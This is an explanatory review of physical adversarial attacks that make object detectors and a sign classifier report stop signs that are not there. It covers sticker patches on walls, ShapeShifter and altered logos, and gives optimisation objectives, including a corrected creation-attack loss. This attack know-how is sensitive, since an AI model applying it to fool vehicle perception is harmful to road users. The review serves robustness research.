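# Adversarial attacks that make object detectors report objects that are not there

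## How an object detector decides that something is there

An object detector is a program that takes a picture and returns a list of boxes, each with a class name such as "dog" or "stop sign" and a score. Robots, surveillance systems and self-driving cars use detectors to identify the objects around them. Sometimes a detector reports an object that is not there, which is called a false detection. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) caused false detections on purpose. They put stickers with a computed pattern on a cupboard, and a popular detector reported stop signs there.

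An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Since 2018, researchers have used stickers, altered pixels, projected images and laser pulses in such attacks to make detectors report signs and obstacles that did not exist. The results look much like the chatbot errors now called hallucinations, though the similarity may be superficial.

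An object detector decides whether anything is present in a picture, and where, and it makes this decision hundreds or thousands of times for each picture. Most early attack research used image classifiers, which are simpler programs. A classifier assigns one label to a whole picture, on the assumption that the picture shows something worth labelling.

### From a picture to 1,805 boxes

Many of the attack experiments used a detector called YOLO v2, short for "You Only Look Once". In *YOLO9000*, Redmon and Farhadi (2016) built its network to shrink a picture by a factor of 32 in each direction, so a picture 608 pixels square becomes a grid of 19 by 19 cells. The network outputs 5 boxes for each of the 361 cells, which makes 1,805 candidate boxes regardless of what the picture shows.

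Each box comes with 85 numbers. Four give its centre, width and height. The fifth is the objectness, a score from 0 to 1 for how likely the box is to contain an object of any kind. The other 80 are class probabilities, one for each kind of object the detector can name, such as a dog or a stop sign. These probabilities assume that the box contains an object, so even a box over bare plaster has a most probable class, and only its low objectness keeps it out of the results.

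The objectness has a more exact definition, which goes back to the first version of YOLO. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, defined it as

$$\Pr(\text{object}) \times \text{IoU},$$

where IoU, intersection over union, is the area that the predicted box shares with the true one divided by the area the two cover together. In training, the target for a cell with no object is zero. Most cells in most pictures are empty, and Redmon and colleagues found that the pull towards zero from all these empty cells often overpowered the signal from the few cells with something in them. They halved the weight of the errors on empty boxes to keep training stable. The network has no further step that checks whether a thing is really present. A blank wall yields no detections because training has pushed 1,805 scores low enough, and an attacker's job is to push one of them back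 up.

The program then multiplies the objectness by the highest class probability to get the confidence of the box, and drops the box if its confidence is below a threshold. A box with an objectness of 0.3 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 has a confidence of 0.15, so the program keeps it at a threshold of 0.1 and drops it at 0.25. Eykholt and colleagues ran YOLO v2 at 0.1 and gave its default as 0.25, while the copy of another detector that they tested had a default of 0.8. Scores from different detectors are not on one scale, but for any given detector a lower threshold makes false detections easier to produce, so an attack's success rate means little unless the threshold is known.

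Several boxes usually remain around each real object, because neighbouring cells respond to it. A filter called non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. *Daedalus* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the procedure and then shows how to attack it. For each class, the filter keeps the box with the highest confidence, discards every other box of that class whose IoU with it reaches a set limit, and repeats the process with the boxes that are left.

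Suppose two boxes, each 100 by 100 pixels, are both labeled "stop sign", and one is 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share an area of 80 by 100, or 8,000 square pixels, and together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 8,000 = 12,000. Their intersection over union (IoU) is 8,000/12,000, or 0.67. With a limit of 0.5, the filter drops the box with the lower confidence score. If the second box were 40 pixels to the right instead, the IoU would be 6,000/14,000, or 0.43, and the detector would report two stop signs.

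NMS compares boxes only with other boxes and never looks at the picture again. It offers no protection against a single false box on an empty wall, since that box has nothing to duplicate. (Wang and colleagues attacked the filter from another side, by shrinking the boxes until they hardly overlapped.)

Later versions kept this scheme and added boxes. YOLO v3 lays three grids of 13×13, 26×26 and 52×52 cells over the picture and predicts 3 boxes per cell, for a total of 10,647 boxes.

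### Detectors that propose first and classify second

YOLO locates and classifies objects in one pass. Older methods either slid a classifier across the image, running it hundreds or thousands of times, or split detection into two steps, according to *A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023). The best-known two-step detector is Faster R-CNN, which *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still calls a leading choice where accuracy matters most.

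*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses a small network for the first step, finding regions likely to contain an object of any kind. At every position, the network gives an objectness score to each of 9 reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, which makes about 20,000 boxes for a picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels. NMS with an overlap limit of 0.7 cuts these to about 2,000. The two boxes in the worked example, with an overlap of 0.67, would both be kept. The detector passes the best-scoring boxes, up to 300 in most of Ren and colleagues' tests, to a second network. This network assigns each box a class or rejects it as background, and adjusts its edges.

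In a two-stage detector, a false object must first rank among the top few hundred regions and then receive a class label. The networks for the two steps share most of their layers, so a pattern that disturbs the shared layers disturbs both steps. Some attack methods work by manipulating the proposal step, so they do not apply to one-pass detectors, which have no such step.

### Adversarial examples

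The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took a picture $x$ that a classifier labelled correctly and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make it output some chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r)=l,$$

with every pixel of $x+r$ staying in the permitted range. For every network and every picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. Random noise did nothing comparable. On handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable left 51% of them correctly classified, while computed changes about a sixteenth as strong brought the figure to zero.

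The computation is ordinary training turned round. In training, the program holds the picture fixed and adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its behaviour. It uses the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction in which a small change would reduce the error. An attacker holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the picture instead. The gradient then gives, for each pixel, whether to make it slightly brighter or slightly darker. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step:

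$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

$J$ is the network's error on the correct answer $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the amount by which every pixel changes. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces $y$ with that answer and subtracts the step instead of adding it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that this method is designed for speed and does not find the smallest possible change; many small steps, with a cap on the total, do better.

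Goodfellow and colleagues argue that invisible changes have such an effect because there are so many of them. A colour picture 608 pixels square consists of about 1.1 million numbers. A hypothetical detector might compute its raw objectness score as a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of average size 0.001. Changing every number by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, in whichever direction raises the sum would increase the raw score by about 4.3. YOLO v2 converts raw scores to the 0-to-1 scale with a logistic curve, on which a rise of 4.3 takes an objectness of 0.05 to about 0.8. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

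A real detector is more complex than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that modern networks come close enough to one because their designers choose nearly linear parts that are easy to train. On this account, adversarial examples fill broad, connected regions, rather than the rare pockets that Szegedy and colleagues had pictured, which random search would seldom hit. The direction of a change also matters more than its exact value. Goodfellow and colleagues supported this account by changing a picture steadily along one such direction and finding that the wrong answers stayed stable over long stretches. Broad regions make it easier for a pattern to work after it is printed and photographed, since printers and cameras never reproduce exact values.

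An appendix to the same work comes closer to false detections than the main text does. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 pictures of random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above 0.5 in 98.35% of cases, with an average confidence of 92.8%. When they changed the last layer so that it judged each digit separately and could in principle reject all ten, the rate fell to 68%. They also tried to make a network trained on small colour photographs report a class they had chosen. Changing the noise by one gradient step towards that class succeeded about 75% of the time on average.

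Image classifiers are usually trained only on pictures that contain an object. A detector's training pictures nearly all include empty background, so it should do much better on noise. It also has an objectness score, which rates whether a region contains any object. But that score is another output of the same kind of network, and an attacker can compute its gradient like any other. The underlying weakness has not gone away. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a theoretical paper, reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

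### Patterns that survive a change of view

An attacker who alters an image file controls every pixel, but one who uses a sticker doesn't, because the camera's distance, its angle and the lighting can all vary. Early tests found that ordinary adversarial examples stopped working after quite minor changes in these conditions, so it seemed possible that real-world systems were safe.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with a method called expectation over transformation. Instead of optimising the pattern for one view, they optimised its average success over a whole range $T$ of random views:

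$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),t(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $t$ is one random view (a rotation, a change of size or lighting, some camera noise), $y$ is the class the attacker wants, and $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original, weighted by $\lambda$. At each gradient step, the program draws new random views, computes how the pattern should change to improve the objective in each, and applies the average change.

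Averaging the log-probability over many views favours patterns that work from all of them. Suppose one pattern gives the wanted class a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead and 0.01 from nine other angles, while another gives 0.7 from all ten. The average log-probability is about −4.1 for the first and −0.36 for the second, so the second scores much higher. Shapes and colours that help in every view build up step by step and remain in the finished pattern, while fine detail that helps at one distance but blurs away at another contributes little to the average.

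Athalye and colleagues tested this on a 3D-printed turtle with a computed surface pattern. In 100 photographs from many viewpoints, a classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82, gave another wrong answer in 16, and was right in 2. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59 out of 100. The wider the range of views, the more the pattern has to change the object's appearance. This matters little for a patch meant to cause a false detection, because the patch can look strange as long as people don't recognise it as a stop sign.

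The method covers only the views that the attacker included. Eykholt and colleagues' first patterns failed when the object moved to another part of the picture, which would put it in different grid cells, so they added random positions and rotations to the optimisation. Their earlier work on classifiers had also used real photographs taken at different distances and angles, because they thought simulation alone could miss subtleties of the physical setting.

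### What the attacker knows

All these computations use the gradient, and computing it exactly requires access to the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, except perhaps its responses to queries. White-box tests are useful for studying worst cases, while black-box attacks are closer to what an outsider could do to a product.

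In a transfer attack, an attacker computes a pattern on an available model and uses it against another. Szegedy and colleagues found in their first experiments that this could work even between networks trained on separate pictures. The effect varied widely. Among six small digit classifiers, examples computed for one caused error rates of 2% to 87% on another. Goodfellow and colleagues also used the linear account to explain transfer. They argued that different networks trained on the same task learn effectively similar weights, so a direction that misleads one tends to mislead another, often towards the same wrong class.

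Transfer is a serious concern for detectors partly because so many projects use the same few models. Wang and colleagues examined 1,696 detection projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that 1,561 used one of seven popular models, many with the same published weights. Someone who attacks an unknown detector may well have an exact copy of it.

### Three kinds of attack, and the one box that matters

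In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) sort targeted attacks on detectors by the error they produce. A vanishing attack makes the detector miss real objects. A fabrication attack, which Eykholt and colleagues call a creation attack, produces false detections. A mislabelling attack changes the class of a real object but leaves its box in place, so that a stop sign is reported as an umbrella.

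Vanishing and fabrication are closely related. Write $L_{\text{obj}}(x,\varnothing)$ for the objectness error that the detector would have on picture $x$ if the correct answer were "nothing here". Chow and colleagues' two attacks repeat the step

$$x \leftarrow x \mp \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L_{\text{obj}}(x,\varnothing)\big),$$

and after each step pull the picture back within a small distance of the original. With the minus sign the picture moves towards one in which the detector finds nothing. With the plus sign it moves away from that, and boxes appear. A mislabelling attack needs a different objective, one that keeps the boxes and the objectness in place while it swaps the class.

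An attacker has to control more boxes to hide an object than to create a false detection. To hide a stop sign, the attacker must get every box that might report it below the threshold, because the detector still reports the sign if even one of its 1,805 boxes passes. Eykholt and colleagues therefore wrote their vanishing objective to minimise the highest stop-sign probability in any box of any cell. NIST also cites the need to suppress every box as the reason detectors are harder to evade than classifiers. To create a false detection, the attacker needs only one box to pass and usually doesn't care which, and NMS removes any weaker duplicates around it.

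False detections are not easy to produce, because the attacker has to raise both objectness and class probability in the same box, starting where training has driven objectness towards zero. Eykholt and colleagues found the creation attack less reliable than the vanishing attack in their first trials, though they had spent much less time on it.

### How researchers score a detector

The standard score for object detectors is not very sensitive to a single false object. It is based on precision, the share of reported objects that are really there, and recall, the share of real objects that the detector reports. A report usually counts as correct if it has the right class and an IoU above 0.5 with the true box. If a set of pictures contains 10 stop signs and a detector reports 8, of which 6 are correct, its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6. Lowering the confidence threshold might give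 12 reports with 8 correct, for a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.8.

Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off for one class. The tester ranks all reports by confidence, goes down the list, and averages the precision at evenly spaced levels of recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over all classes. Recall can change substantially with little change in mAP. When Redmon and Farhadi were developing YOLO v2, they went from 98 boxes per picture to more than a thousand, which raised recall from 81% to 88% but lowered mAP from 69.5 to 69.2.

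Detectors produce many false detections even without an attack. Redmon and colleagues examined the highest-ranked detections of Fast R-CNN, the predecessor of Faster R-CNN, and found that 13.6% of them contained no object. The first YOLO made this error about a third as often. They attributed the difference to YOLO processing the whole image, whereas Fast R-CNN classifies one region at a time. Showing that a pattern caused a false detection therefore requires comparing the result with the same scene without the pattern.

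Suppose a perfect detector is tested on 1,000 real stop signs, and an attacker adds one false sign with the highest confidence of all. Precision at full recall is then 1,000/1,001. The usual calculation of AP assigns each level of recall the highest precision at that level or any higher one, so the AP for stop signs falls from 1 to 0.999. Averaged over 80 classes, this lowers mAP by about a thousandth of a percentage point, even though a car that brakes for the false sign brakes as hard as it would for a real one. Eykholt and colleagues evaluated their creation attack by the number of video frames in which the detector reported a stop sign, rather than by mAP.

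## Stickers on a wall detected as stop signs

Throughout 2017, before Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on a cupboard, researchers disagreed about whether a printed pattern could affect an object detector at all. They were debating attacks that altered the surface of a real stop sign so that a detector would miss or mislabel it. Distance, viewing angle and surroundings matter just as much to an attacker who wants a detector to report a stop sign on a bare wall.

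### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues started the dispute in July 2017 with *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They altered 100 photographs of stop signs to push all of YOLO's outputs towards zero, a vanishing attack. On the image files, the most effective of their three methods cut the detection rate from 30% to zero. They then cropped the signs out of the photographs, altered and printed them, and photographed the prints. From half a metre, YOLO detected 29% of the signs altered by the most effective method and 65% of the unaltered ones. From 1.5 metres, the figures were 27% and 28%, so the alteration made almost no difference.

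Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO reported one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and detected it correctly in the rest. They concluded that a self-driving car could still recognise such a sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames, since the sign would escape detection only from a narrow range of distances.

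The patterns in this test were fairly weak. Each was computed for a single view, and Lu and colleagues conceded that much of the optimisation went into outputs unrelated to the stop sign. Athalye (2017) addressed the single-view limitation about a week later in a reply, *Robust adversarial inputs*. An ordinary adversarial picture of a cat did stop working when enlarged by as little as 0.2%, but a picture optimised over many random sizes and rotations kept working. This was the idea behind expectation over transformation. The question about detectors remained open because the cat pictures were made for classifiers.

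The same month, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) described stop signs covered with printed posters or small stickers. Classifiers mislabeled these signs from a range of distances and angles. Largely the same group later made the cupboard stickers. In October, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the group's pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

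Lu and colleagues thought cropping explained the difference. Evtimov's group had cut each sign out of the picture and scaled it to 32 by 32 pixels before classifying it, and a close crop removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find its own box, and its boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. The detector also takes in the surroundings, which the crop had removed. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that worked against a detector, not that detectors were immune.

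That was a fair account of the evidence, but the experiment provides little evidence about what is possible, because it was a transfer test in which patterns computed for small classifiers were shown to much larger detectors. The point about inaccurate boxes also applies less to false detections, which need only one box.

In December 2017, Lu, Sibai and Fabry produced the missing examples themselves in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and used frames from 12 of the videos to compute a pattern for the whole face of the sign. They optimized the pattern to lower the highest stop-sign score in any box, averaged over the frames. The patterns kept Faster R-CNN from detecting the sign almost every time when pasted into new videos, but two of the three worked only occasionally when printed and stuck to a real sign.

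The third, which was much more conspicuous, worked better. Faster R-CNN detected that sign in 78 of 209 frames, compared with 151 of 205 for an ordinary sign nearby. This comparison probably understates the effect, because the altered sign was 30 inches across and the ordinary one was 20. When Lu and colleagues confined the pattern to part of the sign, as a sticker would, it rarely worked even in digital tests.

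They suggested that small and large changes work in different ways. Tiny changes add up across the network's calculations, as in the linear account of Goodfellow and colleagues, and simple image filters destroy them. Large changes act more like shapes the network has learned to recognise, so they survive filtering and changes of view. This was a hypothesis, but it fits false detections, since a patch on a wall doesn't have to preserve the look of a real object and so can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes.

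Later that month, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) showed in *Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* that two rectangular stickers on a real stop sign made YOLO v2, at its default threshold of 0.25, miss the sign in most of a short video. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017) added in *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* that YOLO v2 detected the sign only from about 3 to 4 feet away, too late for a car to stop. The same stickers also made Faster R-CNN miss the sign in many frames. The note was a few pages long and left the algorithm for a later paper, so other researchers could not yet check the result.

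### ShapeShifter

In April 2018, Chen, Cornelius and colleagues published *ShapeShifter*, their own attack on Faster R-CNN, along with the code. They objected that, in the two December papers, Lu and colleagues had filmed their most successful sign against a background that made it hard even for people to see, and the sticker note had offered only an indoor video at short range.

ShapeShifter is a mislabelling attack. It computes a pattern that, on average over random sizes, positions and backgrounds, pushes Faster R-CNN towards classifying every region it proposes as a chosen target. Chen and colleagues chose "person" and "sports ball" as targets, and also made a version with no particular target. They changed only the red part of a stop sign and left the white letters alone, so people could still recognise it.

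For the main test, the researchers put an altered sign next to an ordinary one in a car park and drove towards the pair from about 200 feet away. The detector reported the ordinary sign in every frame. The attack was designed to change the altered sign's label, but in more than half the frames the detector missed that sign entirely. In the 405 frames of the "person" test, it reported the altered sign as a person in 190, as a stop sign in one, and not at all in 214. In the 445 frames of the "sports ball" test, it reported the sign as a sports ball in 161 and not at all in 284.

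The patterns transferred poorly to other detectors. Chen and colleagues ran seven of them on 15 indoor photographs of the untargeted version, and six found a stop sign in every photograph. The attack still works on the kind of model it was made for. In a test reported in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), an approaching car's object detector missed a printed ShapeShifter sign at 25 and 20 metres, though a second model in the car, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it.

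The "sports ball" sign came close to a false detection. The computed pattern looked like a ball painted in the upper right corner of the sign, and the detector drew its box around that corner. Chen and colleagues suggested that an attacker could put such patterns on a street light or a rubbish bin, where people might take them for street art. They did not test this, though another group had already described a similar attack on sign recognition that used logos and blank signs.

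### The objective of the Creation Attack

Eykholt and colleagues presented their full paper in August 2018 at the USENIX Workshop on Offensive Technologies. Most of it is about making detectors miss stop signs, but it also introduces the Creation Attack, in which a sticker on an ordinary surface makes YOLO v2 report a stop sign. They suggested that such stickers could be used for denial of service, overloading a road-sign detector with false signs until it is useless.

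The attack starts with a patch whose colours a program computes by optimisation. At each step, the program pastes the patch at a random place in a scene, runs the detector, and works out how to change the colours. Because the place varies, the patch cannot depend on one grid cell or one background.

The patch has to raise both the objectness and the stop-sign probability of the same box. Eykholt and colleagues describe a program that first raises the objectness until it passes a limit $\tau$, which they set at 0.2, and then raises only the stop-sign probability.

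The limit of 0.2 fits the detection threshold of 0.1 that they used. A box with an objectness of 0.2 and a stop-sign probability of 0.5 has a confidence of

$$0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.1,$$

which just meets the threshold, so anything above these two values gets the box through. At YOLO's default threshold of 0.25 it would not be enough. Even a stop-sign probability of 1 would give a box with an objectness of 0.2 a confidence of only 0.2, and the detector would drop it. The objectness can drift above 0.2 during the second stage, but nothing in the procedure pushes it there.

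The formula printed in the paper does something different. Write $P_{\text{box}}$ for the objectness of box $b$ in grid cell $s$, and $P(y)$ for the probability of the wanted class $y$ in that box. The printed objective is

$$\text{object} = \big[P_{\text{box}} > \tau\big], \qquad J_c = \text{object} + (1-\text{object})\cdot P(y),$$

where "object" is 1 if the objectness has passed the limit and 0 if it has not. Below the limit, the formula reduces to $J_c = P(y)$, so the program would work on the stop-sign probability and ignore the objectness. Above the limit, it reduces to $J_c = 1$. A constant has no gradient, so the optimisation would stop at the very point where, according to the text, it should turn to the class. The step from 0 to 1 is no help either, because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump.

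Suppose a box on a wall starts with an objectness of 0.05 and a stop-sign probability of 0.02. Under the printed formula, the program might raise the stop-sign probability to 0.9. If the objectness stayed at 0.05, the confidence would be 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, and the detector would report nothing.

An objective that matches the description is

$$J = \begin{cases} P_{\text{box}} & \text{if } P_{\text{box}} \le \tau,\\[2pt] \tau + P(y) & \text{if } P_{\text{box}} > \tau, \end{cases}$$

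which the program tries to make as large as possible. Adding $\tau$ in the second line keeps the score from dropping at the changeover and has no effect on the gradient. In the example, the program would first raise the objectness from 0.05 to just over 0.2, and then the stop-sign probability from 0.02 to above 0.5. If the objectness slipped back below the limit along the way, the first line would apply again and push it back up.

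The workshop and extended versions of the paper print the same formula. The formula is most likely a writing error, since a program that followed it literally would have had no direct way to raise the objectness, and the stickers did work. Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to settle two smaller points. The formula doesn't specify which of the 1,805 boxes it refers to, whereas the one for the vanishing attack takes the maximum over all of them. It also rises as the attack succeeds, although the paper calls it a loss and minimises its other objectives.

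### Why the sticker has to be smooth

The group's earlier method for classifiers limited the overall size of the change, and against detectors it produced grainy patterns that lost their effect as the camera moved away. Eykholt and colleagues replaced that limit with a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(p) = \sum_{i,j} |p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j}| + |p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}|,$$

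where $p_{i,j}$ is the value of the pattern in row $i$ and column $j$.

The pixel rows 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, 0, 1, 1 contain the same values, so a limit on overall size affects them equally. Their total variation differs, at 3 for the first row and 1 for the second. If the camera moves back until each pair of pixels merges into one, the first row becomes 0.5, 0.5, which is plain grey, while the second becomes 0, 1 and keeps its edge. A penalty on total variation steers the optimisation towards patterns like the second row.

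Another term penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Eykholt and colleagues write out the complete objective only for the vanishing attack. With the corrected $J$ in its place, the version for false detections would be

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\, TV(M\cdot\delta) + NPS(M\cdot\delta) - \mathbb{E}\big[J(x + T(M\cdot\delta),\, y)\big].$$

Here $\delta$ is the pattern, $M$ is a mask that confines it to the patch, $NPS$ is the printing penalty, $T$ rotates and places the patch in scene $x$, and $\lambda$ is the weight on the smoothness penalty. The minus sign is needed because the optimization must increase $J$ while reducing the penalties.

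### The test on a cupboard and a wall

Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of the patch on a cupboard and on an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet (about 3 metres). YOLO v2 reported stop signs in 25% to 79% of the frames, depending on the video. In one published frame, it reported all four visible stickers as stop signs.

If a frame counts as a success when the detector reports any one of several stickers, using more copies makes success easier. With four copies that succeeded independently, each sticker would need to work only about 7% of the time to produce a success in 25% of frames, and about 32% of the time to produce one in 79%. Stickers in the same frame share lighting and camera movement, so they are not independent, and the true rates per sticker are probably higher. Still, the published range is the success rate of a group of stickers, not of a single one.

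Eykholt and colleagues do not report how often the detector found stop signs on the same cupboard and wall without stickers. This omission is not very serious here. Detectors do make mistakes without being attacked, but it would be odd for one to report stop signs on plain office furniture in a quarter of all frames.

The paper's vanishing attacks did better on the whole. The table gives the share of video frames in which each attack worked.

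| Attack | Place | YOLO v2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing, poster over the whole sign | indoors | 85.6% | 85.9% |
| Vanishing, poster over the whole sign | outdoors | 72.5% | 40.2% |
| Vanishing, two stickers on the sign | indoors | 85.0% | 58.9% |
| Vanishing, two stickers on the sign | outdoors | 63.5% | 18.9% |
| Creation, several stickers on a flat surface | indoors | 25–79% | not tested |

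The authors, who had spent less time on the Creation Attack, called its results preliminary. They found the attack more sensitive to the size of the sticker, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. They attributed this to having included fewer variations of view when computing the patch, for lack of resources. If they are right, more computation would remove much of the extra sensitivity. The explanation is plausible, since added variations helped Athalye's pictures so much, but the paper does not test it experimentally.

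The rows of the table were also measured under somewhat different conditions. For the vanishing attacks, Eykholt and colleagues started filming 30 feet from the sign and continued until it left the picture, while the creation videos stayed within 10 feet. The low threshold of 0.1 also makes a real sign harder to hide and a false one easier to create. At the default of 0.25, the vanishing figures for YOLO v2 would probably be higher and the creation figures lower, so the real gap may be wider than the one in the table.

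Some of the vanishing successes are also mislabellings, because the paper counts every frame in which the detector reported no stop sign, whatever else it reported. Evtimov's conference poster, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, shows YOLO v2 reporting an umbrella where the stop sign is, so the detector still found an object but got its class wrong. Slides from a University of Washington course identify the video as one of the poster attack. The creation figures don't have this ambiguity, because they count only frames in which the detector reported a stop sign.

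An attacker could produce a false stop sign detection more simply by hanging up a picture of a stop sign. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) raises a similar objection to altered stop signs, since covering a sign with a bag or knocking it over takes less skill than computing a pattern. It adds that self-driving cars have to cope with pedestrians who wear road signs printed on their shirts anyway. The objection applies only partly to the Creation Attack, because a picture of a stop sign is obvious to passersby, while an abstract sticker might be left alone. Eykholt and colleagues assumed that people would ignore their stickers as inconspicuous, but they did not test this.

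The researchers ran the vanishing videos through Faster R-CNN but not the creation videos, so it is unknown whether the creation stickers would work on a detector other than the one they were computed for. The vanishing results suggest that they might work only weakly, since the outdoor success rate of stickers on a real sign fell from 63.5% to 18.9% when the detector changed. The researchers did not test the Creation Attack outdoors or from a moving car, although later groups tested false signs at driving distances and on production cars.

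The paper tests the detector alone, without the rest of a driving system. Eykholt and colleagues note that a real car would generally act on a majority of its recent detections, much as Lu and colleagues had proposed. A false sign detected in 79% of frames would usually reach that majority. One detected in 25% of frames would not if the detections were spread evenly, but it could briefly do so if they were consecutive. The published percentages don't show how the detections were spaced.

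## Logos and blank signs read as traffic signs

Seven months before the Creation Attack appeared, another group made small changes to a round logo so that a sign-recognition program classified it as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0 (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018, *Rogue Signs*). *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) gives the full account and also covers blank discs and tests from a moving car.

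### A circle finder, a classifier and a threshold

The program traces the edges in a video frame and looks for circles among them. It cuts out each one, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and passes it to a neural network trained to classify photographs of 43 types of German traffic sign. The network labels 98.5% of its validation images correctly. The program discards labels with confidence below a threshold.

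This is not a single trained detector like YOLO. The circle finder involves no training, and a clock face gets through it as easily as a speed limit sign. The classifier has no objectness score and no class for "not a sign". It computes a raw score $\phi_i$ for each of the 43 signs and converts these into probabilities,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{43} e^{\phi_j}},$$

which always add up to 1. Even for a picture of a coffee-shop logo, some traffic sign comes out on top, with a probability of at least 1/43. Only the threshold keeps the logo out of the results.

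This program is easier to attack than YOLO in two ways. Its circle finder supplies a box for any round logo, altered or not, so the attacker has to raise only a class probability and not objectness as well. The program also crops and rescales the logo before classifying it, which helps the attacker for the reasons Lu and colleagues gave in the 2017 dispute. Sitawarin and colleagues acknowledge that their method would not extend easily to YOLO v2 or Faster R-CNN, where a pattern has to work wherever it appears in the frame. Their success rates therefore apply to a classifier with a threshold and can't be compared directly with those of the Creation Attack, which targeted a different kind of system.

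### The objective

Most earlier attacks altered a picture of something the classifier knew, such as a stop sign. Sitawarin and colleagues started from outside the training data, with a logo or a plain coloured disc, for which none of the 43 labels is correct. They chose a target sign $T$ and computed a change $\delta$ to the starting picture $x$ by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\; c\cdot\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} F\big(\tau_i(x+M\cdot\delta)\big) + \max\big(\|\delta\|_p,\,L\big),$$

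$$F(x)=\max\Big(\max_{j\neq T}\phi_j(x)-\phi_T(x),\;-K\Big).$$

The first term is an average over $B$ random views, as in expectation over transformation. Each $\tau_i$ tilts the picture, changes its brightness and resizes it. The mask $M$ confines the change to the disc, and $c$ sets the weight of the first term relative to the size of the change.

$F$ is the raw score of the target's strongest rival minus the target's own raw score, with a minimum of $-K$. It is positive while the rival is ahead and falls as the target takes the lead. Once the target leads by $K$ in a view, $F$ stays at $-K$, so that view no longer influences the optimisation, which continues on views where the lead is still too small.

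The constant $K$ thus determines how confident the result must be. If the target leads each of the other 42 signs by at least $K$, its probability is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+42e^{-K}}.$$

A lead of 5 guarantees a probability of 0.78, and a lead of 10 guarantees 0.998. A larger lead hardly changes the confidence, but it leaves a margin for real views that differ from the simulated ones. In a test on altered traffic signs, doubling $K$ raised the success rate under simulated views from 36.65% to 50.91%, but it also made the average change about a third larger, and so easier for people to notice.

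The second term penalises changes larger than a minimum size $L$. Very small changes disappear in printing and filming, so shrinking a change below $L$ does not reduce the penalty further. For the blank discs, the researchers dropped this term and used a mask in the shape of a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!". The program filled the shape with whatever colours produced the target label, and the result looked like graffiti.

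A comparison on 1,000 ordinary traffic-sign pictures shows how much the random views contributed. Without them, and with the change kept as small as possible, the attack succeeded on 96.38% of the image files but in only 9.88% of simulated views. Allowing a much larger change, still without random views, raised the success rate in simulated views to 46.74%. Including the random views, with a change of similar size, raised it to 95.50%. The larger change alone therefore accounts for a little under half of the total gain.

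### Results for image files

Sitawarin and colleagues computed 20 versions of each of seven round logos, each version aimed at a different, randomly chosen traffic sign. As image files, 85.71% of these 140 examples received the intended label. Under random changes of angle, brightness and size, the rate was 65.07%. The average confidence, counting only the examples that succeeded, was 0.975.

The attack succeeded much less often with blank discs. Three colours and six masks, with ten targets for each colour-mask pair, gave 180 examples, of which 29.44% succeeded as image files and 18.72% under simulated views. Confining the change to a fixed shape apparently restricted the attack more than keeping the change small.

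These rates count an example as a success if the classifier ranks the target label highest, even if its confidence is below the threshold. With an average confidence of 0.975, most of the successful logos would pass any ordinary threshold, but some might fail one very close to 1. The simulated views also went straight to the classifier, so they did not test the circle finder.

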